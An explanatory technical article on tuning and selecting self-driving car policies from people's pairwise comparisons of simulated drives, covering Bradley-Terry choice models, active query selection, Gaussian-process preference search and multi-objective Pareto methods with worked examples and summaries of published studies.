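# Choosing Self-Driving Policies from Human Comparisons of Simulated Drives: Methods, Trade-offs and Safety

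## What does it mean to choose a driving policy by comparing simulated drives?

A driving policy is the program, or the particular setting of a program, that turns what a self-driving car senses into steering, braking and acceleration. Most such programs can drive in many styles. One way to choose among them is to run the candidate policies in a simulator, show a person pairs of the resulting drives, and ask which drive in each pair is better. After enough answers, a computer can estimate what the person wants from a drive and search for a policy that matches.

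Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024) use a simple simulated scene in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*. A red car follows a white car along a road towards a goal. The white car performs the same sequence of actions every time. Suppose that in clip A the red car closes in quickly, brakes late and reaches the goal early, while in clip B it hangs well back and arrives several seconds later. In a single query, a person watches both clips and picks one.

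The simulator is the program that calculates, step by step, how the cars move in response to the policy's commands. The red car's trajectory is its path and speed over one clip. An objective is a quality used to judge policies, and Astudillo and colleagues use four: lane keeping (staying close to the centre of the lane), speed tracking (holding the intended speed), heading angle and collision avoidance. They use the term "decision-maker" for the person or group who answers the comparison questions.

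The developer chooses a policy based on a decision-maker's judgments of individual trajectories. In a scene with no randomness, each policy produces one trajectory, so choosing a clip amounts to choosing a policy for that scene. That policy may still do badly in a different scene, such as a wet roundabout. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, warn that what a program learns from comparisons depends strongly on the environments and trajectories used in training.

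### Why ask for comparisons, and why in a simulator?

Instead of asking people to compare simulated drives, a developer could write a formula for good driving. The formula would take measurements such as the distance from the lane centre, the speed error and the gap to other cars, multiply each by a weight, and add them up. A computer would then search for the policy with the best total.

Measuring how a car drives is easier than deciding how much weight each measurement should get. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses a small driving simulator and scores lane-keeping as the average of $e^{-30d^2}$ over the drive, where $d$ is the distance to the nearest lane centre in the simulator's own units. A car that stays on the centre line scores 1, a car that stays 0.1 units away scores 0.74, and a car that stays 0.2 units away scores 0.30. But hardly anyone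 could say how many centimetres off the lane centre are worth one extra kilometre per hour. The weights also interact, so a developer can't settle them one at a time. *Multi-Objective Optimization of a Path-following MPC for Vehicle Guidance* (Gharib, Stenger and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a reason for automating the search. And some qualities, such as how comfortable a drive feels, can't be measured directly.

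Choosing the better of two drives is much easier for a person than demonstrating good driving for the program to imitate. Sadigh and colleagues note that some behaviour, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, adds that demonstrations to robots are often poor because remote control is awkward and people have cognitive limits.

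A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so the program needs many choices. In the driving test of Astudillo and colleagues, each run used 10 randomly chosen queries followed by 100 that the algorithm selected. Each query showed two clips, for a total of 220 drives to tune four parameters. On a test track, each of those drives would need a car, a stretch of road and a passenger. Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, found that standard preference search needed an impractical number of drives in their setting once they tuned more than three parameters.

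The search also has to try bad settings to learn that they are bad. On a real road, a passenger would feel each of them and some might end in a crash, but in a simulator nobody is at risk. The developer can also start both clips from the same position with the same traffic, which can't be done on a public road, so that any difference between them comes from the policies.

Simulation can help even when the final judge is a passenger in a real car. In *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data*, Theiner, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2026) first scored simulated drives by how closely they resembled recorded human driving, then asked for preferences. A search that used preferences alone needed roughly 10 to 15 queries, or 20 to 30 drives, to reach the quality that the combined method had before its first query. The passenger in this experiment was a computer model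 with known preferences, so the researchers could measure exactly how far each search was from the best answer. The experiment doesn't show how many queries a real passenger would have to answer.

### Why the goals conflict

If one policy were best at everything, a developer would have no need of anybody's preferences. Physics mostly rules this out.

A car rounding a bend has a lateral acceleration of $v^2/r$, where $v$ is its speed and $r$ is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a 50 m radius, this is 2 m/s² at 10 m/s (36 km/h) and 4.5 m/s² at 15 m/s (54 km/h), so increasing the speed by half more than doubles the acceleration. Gharib and colleagues cap lateral acceleration at 0.3 g, about 2.9 m/s², which limits the car to about 12 m/s on this bend.

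Holding 15 m/s therefore has drawbacks, including less accurate lane-keeping. If the steering responds a fifth of a second late as the bend begins, a car at 10 m/s runs 2 m straight on and ends up 4 cm wide of the centre line. At 15 m/s it runs 3 m and ends up 9 cm wide. The policy can also cut the corner, deliberately leaving the centre line to follow a gentler curve, but this reduces lateral acceleration surprisingly little. On a right-angle bend, a car that swings 85 cm outside the centre line at each end and passes 85 cm inside it in the middle follows an arc of about 55 m radius, and its lateral acceleration falls only from 4.5 to 4.1 m/s². To get below 0.3 g at that speed, it would have to stray about 4.5 m each way, far outside any normal lane, so it has to slow down or give the passengers a rough ride.

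Speed in the bend also eats into safety, because the tyres have to share their grip between cornering and braking. The 2025 planner of Theiner and colleagues enforces this with the constraint

$$\left(\frac{a_x}{a_{x,\max}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{a_y}{a_{y,\max}}\right)^2 \le 1,$$

where $a_x$ is acceleration or braking along the road and $a_y$ is acceleration across it. Take both maxima to be 5 m/s², purely for illustration. A car cornering at 2 m/s² can still brake at 4.6 m/s². At 4.5 m/s² it can brake at only 2.2 m/s², which is bad news if there is a cyclist around the corner.

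Clearance conflicts with lane keeping even on a straight road. Suppose a car 1.8 m wide is driving in a lane 3.5 m wide, and a parked car juts half a metre into the lane. A policy that keeps the car exactly in the centre will pass with a gap of 35 cm. To leave a full metre, it has to move 65 cm off centre, which lowers its lane-keeping score even though moving over is sensible. It could instead stay centred and pass slowly, but then it would score worse on speed.

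People settle such conflicts differently, and sometimes alarmingly. In one of the driving studies in his thesis, Bıyık reports that one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road. Another regarded some collisions as near misses and thought them acceptable to maintain speed.

When goals conflict, a developer can still throw out the policies that are bad bargains for everyone. Suppose three policies drive the same route:

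- Policy A strays 10 cm from the lane centre on average and averages 36 km/h.
- Policy B strays 25 cm and averages 50 km/h.
- Policy C strays 30 cm and averages 45 km/h.

C is both less accurate and slower than B, so anyone who cares only about these two objectives should prefer B to C. A and B are each better on one objective, so neither is better overall without a judgment about which objective matters more. Their outcomes form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Gharib and colleagues compute a Pareto front for lane deviation, speed error and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and suggest using it as a decision aid.

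The front narrows the choice, but somebody still has to decide whether 14 km/h is worth 15 cm. The problem is harder when the objectives are latent, meaning that nobody measures them, because the program then has to infer them from comparisons alone and can only estimate where the front is.

### How a choice becomes a probability

People are not perfectly consistent. Show someone the same two clips on Monday and on Thursday and the answer may change, especially if the drives are about equally good. A program that treated each answer as certain would soon run into contradictions, so most methods assume that the better drive is only more likely to win. Write $R_A$ and $R_B$ for how much the person values the two drives. The usual rule is

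$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_A/\lambda}}{e^{R_A/\lambda} + e^{R_B/\lambda}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)/\lambda}}.$$

This is the logistic rule, also known as the Bradley–Terry model after the two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability depends only on the difference between the two drives' values and on $\lambda$, which sets how noisy the answers are. With $\lambda = 1$, A has a 50% chance of winning if the values are equal, 73% if A's value is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 98% if it is higher by 4. For a noisier person with $\lambda = 2$, an advantage of 2 gives A only a 73% chance.

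Inconsistent choices are therefore useful for estimating how large the advantage is. If a person picks A in 73 showings out of 100, then under the rule A is ahead by about one unit of noise. If the person picks A every time, we can tell from this pair alone that A is well ahead, but not by how much.

Astudillo and colleagues ask for a separate answer on each objective and give each its own noise level. Both Theiner papers replace the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape. Both curves assume that mistakes depend only on how far apart the two drives are in value, and this assumption matters more than the choice of curve. It fails when a viewer is tired or has misread the question.

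### Four uses of comparisons

Researchers use comparisons for several different jobs, and a result from one job may say little about another.

When **tuning a controller**, the developer adjusts a few numbers in an existing program. The controller in the scene with the red and white cars has four. Two control how fast the red car approaches the goal or the other car, one controls how strongly it corrects its heading, and one sets the distance at which it switches from following the goal to avoiding a collision. In the 2026 work, Theiner and colleagues tune five weights that set how heavily a planner penalises speeding up, braking, lateral acceleration, and jerk along and across the road. In an early proposal of this kind, *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018), the user says whether one setting of a driverless car's motion planner is more comfortable than another, less comfortable,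 or equally comfortable.

**Choosing among finished policies.** Suppose a team has five finished policies and wants to deploy one without adjusting it further. Five policies make only ten pairs, so each participant can judge every pair, as 50 people did in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021). The method can only choose from the policies the team has built, so if all five follow other cars too closely, the winner will too.

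**Learning a reward function.** A reward function is a formula that scores any trajectory. Its weights are hard to set by hand, but they can be learned from comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues use a weighted sum of four features, which are closeness to the lane centre, speed, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, use seven, including distance from the road's edge and a preference for the right-hand lane. They built a pool of 7,000 queries from 19 plausible reward functions and 40 environments. Every clip showed the best possible drive under some reward function, so people were in effect choosing between formulas. A planner can apply the learned formula to scenes nobody has compared, but the formula only weighs the features on its list. If smoothness isn't one of them, collecting more comparisons won't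 add it.

**Fine-tuning a neural driving model.** A large neural network has no short list of adjustable numbers with plain meanings. Developers can train the whole network on pairs of planned paths, making the preferred path more likely and the rejected one less likely. The method comes from language models, which companies train on people's choices between two written answers. Because the network has so many numbers to adjust, the few dozen or few hundred comparisons that suffice for a small controller are unlikely to be enough.

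Early driving research in this area focused mostly on reward functions. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues used a program that generated pairs of drives for people to compare, choosing pairs that would rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. Two years later Bıyık and colleagues showed that this strategy can produce pairs that look almost identical. In simulations with 15 participants, they tested a method that favours questions people can answer. Bhatia and colleagues then asked about separate criteria, such as aggressiveness and collision risk, as well as overall preference. Astudillo and colleagues also kept the objectives separate, but aimed to map the whole Pareto front before anyone commits to a policy. Their driving experiment used a computer instead of human participants. It calculated which clip was better on each objective and added random noise to its answers.

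## How does a program learn a preference from a person's comparisons?

In the simplest case, one person compares two drives and says which they prefer overall. (Judging lane keeping, speed and safety separately requires additional methods.) Researchers handle this case in two main ways. In reward learning, they assume that people score a drive by a weighted sum of its features, and the program estimates the weights. In preferential Bayesian optimization, the program doesn't make that assumption and searches directly for the controller settings whose drives the person likes best.

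### Updating the weights

Written out, the weighted sum is

$$R = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_n\phi_n,$$

where the $\phi$s are features such as speed or closeness to the lane centre, and the $w$s are the weights. Everybody shares the same features, but the weights are personal.

The program gives every candidate set of weights a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise these probabilities after each answer. It multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that the person would give that answer if those weights were correct, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

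Suppose that only clearance and speed matter, and that there are only two candidates. The "cautious" weights are 3 for clearance and 1 for speed, and the "fast" weights are 1 and 2. Clip A scores one unit better than clip B on clearance and one unit worse on speed. The cautious weights put A ahead by 3 − 1 = 2, so the logistic rule with $\lambda = 1$ gives A a 0.88 chance of winning. The fast weights put A behind by 1, which gives it a 0.27 chance. The two candidates start at even odds, and the person picks A. The probability of the cautious weights becomes

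$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.88}{0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.5 \times 0.27} \approx 0.77.$$

If the person picks the roomier clip again on a similar query, the probability of the cautious weights rises to 0.91. If the person picks the faster clip instead, it drops to 0.35, below its starting value, because the cautious weights gave that answer only a 0.12 chance. One careless click can undo the effect of a sensible answer, but later answers can correct the error.

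Real weights vary continuously, so the computer works with a random sample of them. Bıyık and colleagues measured progress by how closely the directions of 100 sampled sets of weights matched that of the true weights. The overall size of the weights matters less, since doubling every weight has the same effect on the answers as halving the noise.

### Choosing the next question

Many randomly chosen pairs teach the program almost nothing. For instance, if one drive is better on every feature, any sensible weights predict the same answer. Active methods therefore choose the pair whose answer should teach the program the most.

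Sadigh and colleagues used a criterion called volume removal. In the example above, the two products before rescaling are 0.44 and 0.135, which add up to 0.575, so the answer removed the other 0.425. Picking B would have removed 0.575. Weighting each amount by how likely that answer was gives an expected removal of 0.49, and the method chooses the query with the highest expected removal. Sadigh (2017) explains in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* that the program builds both clips from scratch, using continuous optimization to adjust the car's actions. In a simulated driving task, this method learned the weights faster than methods that chose queries passively or didn't build their own.

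But if the two clips are identical, every candidate gives each clip a 0.5 chance of being chosen, so either answer removes exactly half the volume. The score is 0.50, which beats the useful query's 0.49. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query made of identical clips always reaches the maximum score. Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimizer usually failed to find that maximum and settled on some other pair.

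They replaced it with information gain, the number of bits that the answer should reveal about the weights:

$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_w\left[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\right].$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the person's weights, so it measures how random the person's answers are. For identical clips, both terms are 1 bit and the gain is zero. For the cautious-or-fast query, the gain is 0.98 − 0.68 = 0.30 bits. It would approach 1 bit if cautious people almost always picked A and fast people almost always picked B. Such a query is also easy to answer, so the formula doesn't need a separate term for easiness.

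Bıyık and colleagues tested this on people by giving each participant 15 queries from each method, in random order, without saying which method each came from. People rated the information-gain queries as easier, and in the driving task they reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart. At the end they watched the drive that each learned formula scored highest, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

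Both criteria look only one question ahead, because planning a whole questionnaire in advance is computationally intractable. With information gain, a program that asks three times as many questions as the best possible sequence is guaranteed about 95% of that sequence's information, provided it chooses from a finite set of queries and sampling errors are negligible. The program can also use information gain to decide when to stop. It assigns each question a penalty in bits and stops when no remaining question is expected to provide enough information to offset its penalty.

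### The Driver simulator

Much of this work uses the same small test bed, called Driver, which shows two cars on a three-lane road from above. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which eight numbers describe the whole scene: each car's position along the road, position across it, heading and speed. The car that the policy doesn't control starts in the right-hand lane and moves to the middle one, following the same path whatever the policy does. Driver has no pedestrians or junctions, and the policy always has the exact position of everything in the scene.

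Its formula for collision avoidance is

$$-e^{-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)},$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the distances between the cars across and along the road. A car exactly on top of the other one scores −1. A car driving level with it in the next lane, 0.17 units away, scores −0.82. So the formula doesn't treat contact as a special event, and a crash costs only a little more than ordinary driving side by side. Results from Driver are good evidence about how quickly an algorithm learns someone's weights. They are poor evidence that the weights would produce safe driving.

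### Asking why, and learning what is missing

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* tried to get more from each query by also asking which feature was most responsible for the person's choice. The program assumes that people tend to name the feature with the largest weighted difference between the clips. In the cautious-or-fast example, someone with the cautious weights would name clearance with probability 0.88, and someone with the fast weights would name it with probability 0.27. These happen to be the same numbers as before, so the answer "A, because of clearance" would raise the probability of the cautious weights to 0.91 after a single query.

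That overstates what the reason adds. The example has only two features, and each favors a different drive, so anyone who picks A on its merits must have done so for clearance, and giving that reason adds no information. The program counts the same evidence twice because it treats the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are known. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* describes this assumption as a design choice. With the study's seven features, the reason does add information.

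Ten students answered 20 queries of each type. They then compared the resulting drives in 10 new scenes and chose the drive learned with reasons 74% of the time. Both methods used the same number of queries, but each query with reasons contained two questions, so the result doesn't show that asking for reasons saves a person's time. The pool of 7,000 queries also came from reward functions that the researchers had screened to remove, for example, any that encouraged crashing, so some of the good behaviour was in place before the students answered any questions.

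The features themselves may be wrong. Katz and colleagues kept four hand-written features and used a small neural network to learn a fifth from each person's answers. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries, plus a common set of 75 used as the test. The learned feature improved predictions of the test answers for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The gains were largest for people whose choices the hand-written features had explained poorly.

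With the hand-written features alone, all but one participant ended up with the same optimal drive. The other participant had often picked clips of the car going backwards, and their optimal drive began in reverse. With the learned feature, the drives differed from person to person. They stayed on the road and avoided collisions for everyone except the participant whose predictions hadn't improved.

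Even a learned feature depends on the network's inputs. The network received the distance between the two cars but not which car was in front, so it couldn't represent a preference for being ahead. Adding another input fixed this for one participant but not for all of them.

Katz and colleagues also found a weakness in choosing queries by information gain. One query this method produced offered a choice between a car that repeatedly hit the other vehicle and one that left the road and drove backwards. An answer would give information about the weights, but hardly anyone has a considered view on which is better. Katz and colleagues instead picked two sets of weights that were both plausible and far apart, and showed the best drive under each.

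### Asking during the drive

The studies so far collect all the answers before the car drives. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) asked the questions during the drive instead. They used a different simulator, a crowded highway where the car can speed up, slow down, change lane left or right, or carry on. At each step the program estimates how much knowing the person's answer would improve the drive, and asks only when the improvement exceeds a threshold. A typical question comes when the car is stuck behind a slower one and can't move left. An aggressive driver would pass on the right, while a more relaxed one would slow down.

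Twenty-two participants each stated a preferred lane, a preferred speed between 20 and 30 m/s, and which mattered more. These preferences often conflicted because the traffic in a lane largely determines its speed. For people who put speed first, the car's average speed was 7.9% away from their target, compared with 14.7% when the program asked whenever it was uncertain and 11.3% when it asked at random moments. People who put their lane first got it only 56% of the time, compared with 51% and 47% for those two methods, respectively. The lane figures are too close to separate the methods, given standard errors of 5 to 10 percentage points.

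Myers and colleagues assume that the person answers immediately. That is fine in a simulator that can wait for the answer, but they acknowledge that the assumption may fail in city driving.

### Searching the controller's settings directly

Preferential Bayesian optimization starts from the controller. Suppose it has five adjustable numbers, which together make up a setting $\theta$. The person's liking for the resulting drive is an unknown function $g(\theta)$. The program models this function with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every setting. The search then goes round a loop:

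1. Before any answers, every setting has the same estimated utility and a wide uncertainty. A covariance function encodes the assumption that similar settings produce similarly likeable drives.
2. The program chooses two settings, the simulator runs both, and the person picks the better drive.
3. The answer raises the estimate for the winning setting and its neighbours, and lowers it around the loser. The exact result has no neat formula, so the computer approximates it.
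4. The program uses the new estimates to choose the next pair, and returns to step 2.

For the last step, Theiner and colleagues use the "expected utility of the best option", $\mathbb{E}[\max\{g(\theta_a), g(\theta_b)\}]$. Suppose the program could show two familiar settings, both with an estimated utility of 1.0, where the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.2. The better of the two has an expected utility of about 1.08. If the program instead pairs one of these with a less familiar setting, estimated at 0.6, and the standard deviation of the difference is 1.5, the expected utility of the better one rises to about 1.42. The rule prefers this second pair because the unfamiliar setting could turn out to be excellent, and if it doesn't, the familiar one is still available. The rule therefore explores uncertain settings that might be better and stops sampling regions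 that are almost certainly bad.

A Gaussian process can represent tastes that a weighted sum can't, such as liking brisk acceleration only when the braking is gentle, but it needs more data. With five values per parameter, three parameters give 125 settings and five give 3,125, and each answer informs only the settings near the two that were shown. A search over settings also finds the best one only for the route and controller in the test, whereas learned reward weights can at least be used to plan in a new scene. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes a middle way, which scores drives rather than settings but uses a Gaussian process instead of a weighted sum and chooses its queries actively.

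### Borrowing from human drivers

Recordings of people driving can give the search a head start. In 2025 Theiner and colleagues used recordings of 22 laps of a 2.4 km handling track, driven in five styles by advanced drivers told to drive either comfortably or quickly. They turned four of the styles into a "virtual decision-maker", a program that scores a simulated lap by how probable it would be for those drivers. The program scored all 3,125 settings on a grid, which gave more than 4.8 million possible pairs. They kept the 243 pairs with the largest differences and fed them to the search as already answered comparisons, with a higher noise level so that a real passenger's answers would count for more.

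The passenger was also a program, built in the same way from the fifth style. In one run, the ordinary search took about 60 queries, or 120 laps, to match what the informed search found with its first query. The informed search did better in all the trials, five for each method, and mostly avoided the extreme speeds that the ordinary search tried.

In the 2026 version, Theiner and colleagues model how much the passenger likes a setting as its score for resembling human drivers plus a correction, and use comparisons to learn only the correction. The head start of 10 to 15 queries was smaller than in 2025, but the two aren't directly comparable, partly because the 2026 figure is based on the setting the program would recommend and the 2025 figure on the best setting it had tried.

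Both experiments suit the method because the simulated passenger wants a car that drives like a human, on a track where the program has already studied human drivers. Real passengers may want something different. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* cites an earlier study, by some of the same researchers, in which people thought they wanted an autonomous car to drive like them but preferred a more defensive one. If real passengers are similar, recordings of human drivers would start the search with a driving style that is too aggressive, and the program would need some of the queries it had saved to correct this.

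### Do people answer the way the models assume?

All these methods assume that a person has a stable preference, which their answers reveal. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before they began, to encourage consistency, and Myers and colleagues told theirs to express consistent preferences. Outside a laboratory, the same person may want one kind of drive when late for a train and another when travelling with a sleeping child. Averaging the answers from both occasions could produce a driving style that suits neither. Katz and colleagues mention earlier work in which the program has several sets of weights and switches between them according to the user's state.

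A pilot for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* found that mistakes also depend on more than the gap in value between the clips. People's choices were much less noisy when they also had to give a reason. For a reward gap of 0.5, the fitted noise levels imply that they would pick the better drive 94% of the time, compared with 69% for plain comparisons. The difference may come from the clips, since the program chose pairs that differed in only a few features when asking for a reason. Either way, the noise changed with the format of the question, so a program that used one fixed noise level would have given some answers too much weight or others too little.

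Letting people say "about equal" is an easy way to improve learning. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, two equally good drives get that answer 46% of the time. When one drive's reward is 2 higher, the option lowers the chance of picking the wrong drive from 12% to 5%. It also reduced wrong answers and sped up learning in their simulations. But a more realistic model of the person doesn't always help. In simulations for *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, letting simulated people skip the question about reasons improved learning as long as the program ignored the skips. When the program tried to predict them, the probability it gave to weights close to the true ones fell from at least 0.8 to 0.23, apparently because the prediction interfered with volume removal.

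A deeper problem is what people are judging when they watch a clip. The weighted sum adds up reward over the clip and stops when the clip does. Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), compared this with regret, which is how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. In a setting without randomness,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\right],$$

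where $V^*$ is the most reward that a car could still collect from that point on.

For example, a viewer might compare two short clips of a car approaching stationary traffic. In clip A the car keeps its speed and earns 10 points, but by the end a crash is unavoidable and the best possible future is worth −50. In clip B it brakes early and earns 7 points, with a future worth 20. Summed reward favours A by 3 points. With the futures included, B is worth 67 points more than A, so if B is the best the car could have done, B's regret is 0 and A's is 67. A viewer who can see what is about to happen will choose B, and a program that assumes viewers choose by summed reward will treat this as evidence that the viewer dislikes speed.

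Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a simple deterministic task and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the program assumes summed reward. The program learns how good each action is compared with the best alternative, and treats that as the reward. Most driving studies, including the one by Sadigh and colleagues, assume summed reward. Myers and colleagues instead assume that people judge an action by how well the drive could go after it. According to *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to learn with and so much research already builds on it.

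For simulated drives, part of the remedy is to choose carefully where clips start and end. If both clips start from the same position, they have the same $V^*(\text{start})$. If both also run until the manoeuvre is over and the cars are equally well placed, they have the same $V^*(\text{end})$, and the two models rank them identically. The models disagree most when a clip ends just before the consequences of the driving appear.

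## How can comparisons map the trade-off between lane keeping, speed and safety?

A single overall answer doesn't show whether someone preferred a clip for its speed, its clearance or something else. Mapping the Pareto front requires knowing how each policy does on each objective, so Astudillo and colleagues (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, May 2025) ask one question per objective. After watching two clips, the person says which car kept to its lane better, which held its speed better, and so on. The answers can favor different cars, and nobody has to say which objective matters more.

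### One round of the search

Their algorithm is called dueling scalarized Thompson sampling. It keeps a separate Gaussian process for each objective and fits it to the answers about that objective alone. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program updates its models with all the answers so far.
2. It draws a random set of weights, one per objective, that add up to 1.
3. From each model it draws a random function that is consistent with the answers. Together these functions make one complete guess at how every setting scores on every objective. The program then draws a second, independent guess.
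4. For each guess, it finds the setting with the best combined score under the weights from step 2.
5. The simulator runs both settings, and the person answers one question per objective.

Thompson sampling means acting on a random guess as if it were true. The two guesses agree where the program has plenty of data, but where it has little, they disagree and lead to quite different drives. Both guesses use the same weights, so the two clips are candidates for the same stretch of the front. New weights in the next round move the search to another stretch.

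The rule doesn't account for how easy a query is to answer. As the guesses converge, the two clips grow more alike, which can produce the indistinguishable pairs that information gain avoids. The method also assumes that errors on different objectives are independent. A viewer startled by a near miss might also mark the same clip down on speed and lane keeping, and the program would count one bad impression as several pieces of evidence.

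Four parameters are few enough for this kind of search. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (Menn, Kober and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing preferential methods struggle with larger problems because they search the whole space of settings at once, and it proposes searching locally instead. Local search probably suits someone who wants one good policy better than someone who wants to see the whole Pareto front.

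### Turning several scores into one

Step 4 needs a formula that combines the scores. The obvious choice is a weighted sum, but it has a blind spot. Suppose three policies have these scores, where higher is better:

| Policy | Lane keeping | Speed | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 |

Policy P keeps to its lane accurately and leaves plenty of room, but it is slow. Policy R is fast but drives carelessly. Policy Q is middling on all three objectives. None of them is at least as good as another on every objective, so all three are on the Pareto front.

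Yet no weighted sum ever selects Q, because Q lies in a dent in the front and weighted sums can't select points there. P's and R's scores average 0.60, 0.625 and 0.60 on the three objectives, which equals or beats Q on each. So whatever the weights, their totals average at least 0.60, which is Q's total, and one of them always beats Q. With equal weights, P gets 0.67, Q gets 0.60 and R gets 0.55.

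Q is worth finding for anyone who wants a balanced drive. A developer could instead toss a coin before each trip to choose between P and R. This would give a slightly better average than Q, but each passenger would get either a slow drive or a careless one.

Astudillo and colleagues use a formula called the augmented Chebyshev scalarization:

$$s(y) = \min_j \{c_j y_j\} + \rho \sum_j c_j y_j,$$

where $y_j$ is the policy's score on objective $j$, the weights $c_j$ add up to 1, and $\rho$ is a small positive constant. The first term is the policy's weakest weighted score, so brilliance on one objective can't make up for failure on another. The second term mostly breaks ties. If another policy scored 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7, its weakest score would be the same as Q's under equal weights, and the second term would correctly put it ahead.

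Take $\rho = 0.05$. With equal weights, Q now wins:

| Policy | Equal weights | Weights 0.45, 0.10, 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.133 | 0.070 |
| Q | **0.230** | 0.090 |
| R | 0.128 | **0.116** |

In the last column, speed has a weight of only 0.10, yet R, the fastest policy, wins. In a weighted sum, an objective with a small weight hardly matters. Here, the small weight shrinks the speed scores until speed is every policy's lowest weighted score, so the policy with the best speed wins. (If the speed weight drops below about 0.035, with the rest split evenly, the second term determines the winner, which is P.) The weights are therefore a poor guide to anyone's priorities. The algorithm draws them at random to spread its queries along the front, and the person never sees them.

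### The driving test

Researchers usually compare search methods by hypervolume, a number that measures how good a set of policies is. If policies are scored only on lane keeping and speed, each policy can be plotted as a point that covers the rectangle between itself and a fixed reference point. The hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. With three objectives it is a volume, and the same measure extends to more.

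With the reference point at zero on both axes, P, Q and R together cover an area of 0.555, while P and R alone cover 0.465. If the reference point moves to 0.3 on both axes, the rectangles for P and R vanish, leaving only Q's area of 0.09. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) warn that hypervolume is sensitive to the reference point, and add that it favours policies in the middle of the range.

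The driving test of Astudillo and colleagues used the scene with the red and white cars, with its four controller parameters, four objectives, and 10 random and 100 chosen queries per run. They repeated the experiment 30 times with different starting queries, and compared their algorithm with five others:

- random choice of settings;
- qParEGO, which also draws random Chebyshev weights, but picks settings by how much they should improve on the best combined score so far;
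- qEHVI, which picks settings by how much they should increase the hypervolume;
- qMES, which picks settings by how much they should reveal about the best achievable scores;
- a standard preference search with a single model, which gets one overall answer per query from a simulated person who weighs the objectives differently each time.

Dueling scalarized Thompson sampling reached the highest hypervolume in the driving test. It also came first in four of the other five test problems, tying with qParEGO in one, and came second to qMES in the fifth, which was about designing cars to protect people in crashes. In the driving test, it took 32 seconds on average, about the same as qParEGO and less than half as long as qMES. Showing four clips per query instead of two improved all three algorithms the researchers tried it with.

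A computer answered all these queries in place of a person. The researchers set the noise in its answers so that it made a mistake 20% of the time, on average, when comparing two settings that were both in the top 1% on the objective in question. It made fewer mistakes when the difference between the settings was clearer.

A real person would have to answer 440 questions, four for each of the 110 queries. If each clip lasts ten seconds and each answer takes five, that would take about 73 minutes for one scene. Astudillo and colleagues don't test whether anyone could keep judging heading angle accurately for that long.

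Random choice, qParEGO, qEHVI and qMES used the same models and received the same kind of answers, so any difference in results comes from how they chose queries. The comparison with the single-model search is less informative, because that search had a worse model and also received only one answer per query where the others received four. The experiment can't separate these two effects, but it does show what a developer gives up by asking only for an overall verdict from someone who hasn't decided what they want.

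The researchers calculated hypervolume from the true scores of all the settings that had appeared in a query. A search therefore gets credit for showing a good setting even if the noisy answers leave the program unsure that it is good. With a real person, the true scores are unknown, so nobody could calculate this number.

### What the search is guaranteed to find

Astudillo and colleagues also prove that the search is consistent. As the number of queries grows without limit, the program's probability that a setting is on the Pareto front tends to 1 if it is and to 0 if it isn't.

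The theorem covers a slightly different algorithm from the one in the main experiment. With a small fixed probability, this version replaces the second clip with one from a reference setting that never changes. In the proof, the algorithm compares each promising setting with the reference infinitely often, which determines how far the setting is from the reference on each objective. Researchers can then compare any two settings by subtracting their distances. When the researchers used the reference in about 5 of the 100 queries, the results were almost identical.

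The theorem also requires a finite list of settings, but the controller's four parameters vary continuously. A developer could use a grid, and five values per parameter would give 625 settings. The theorem also assumes that the Gaussian processes could have produced the true scores and that the answers follow the logistic rule. Its most important limitation is that it gives no rate, so a developer can't use it to work out how close the program will be after 110 queries or any other number. Astudillo and colleagues note that such bounds are unknown even for the simpler version with one objective.

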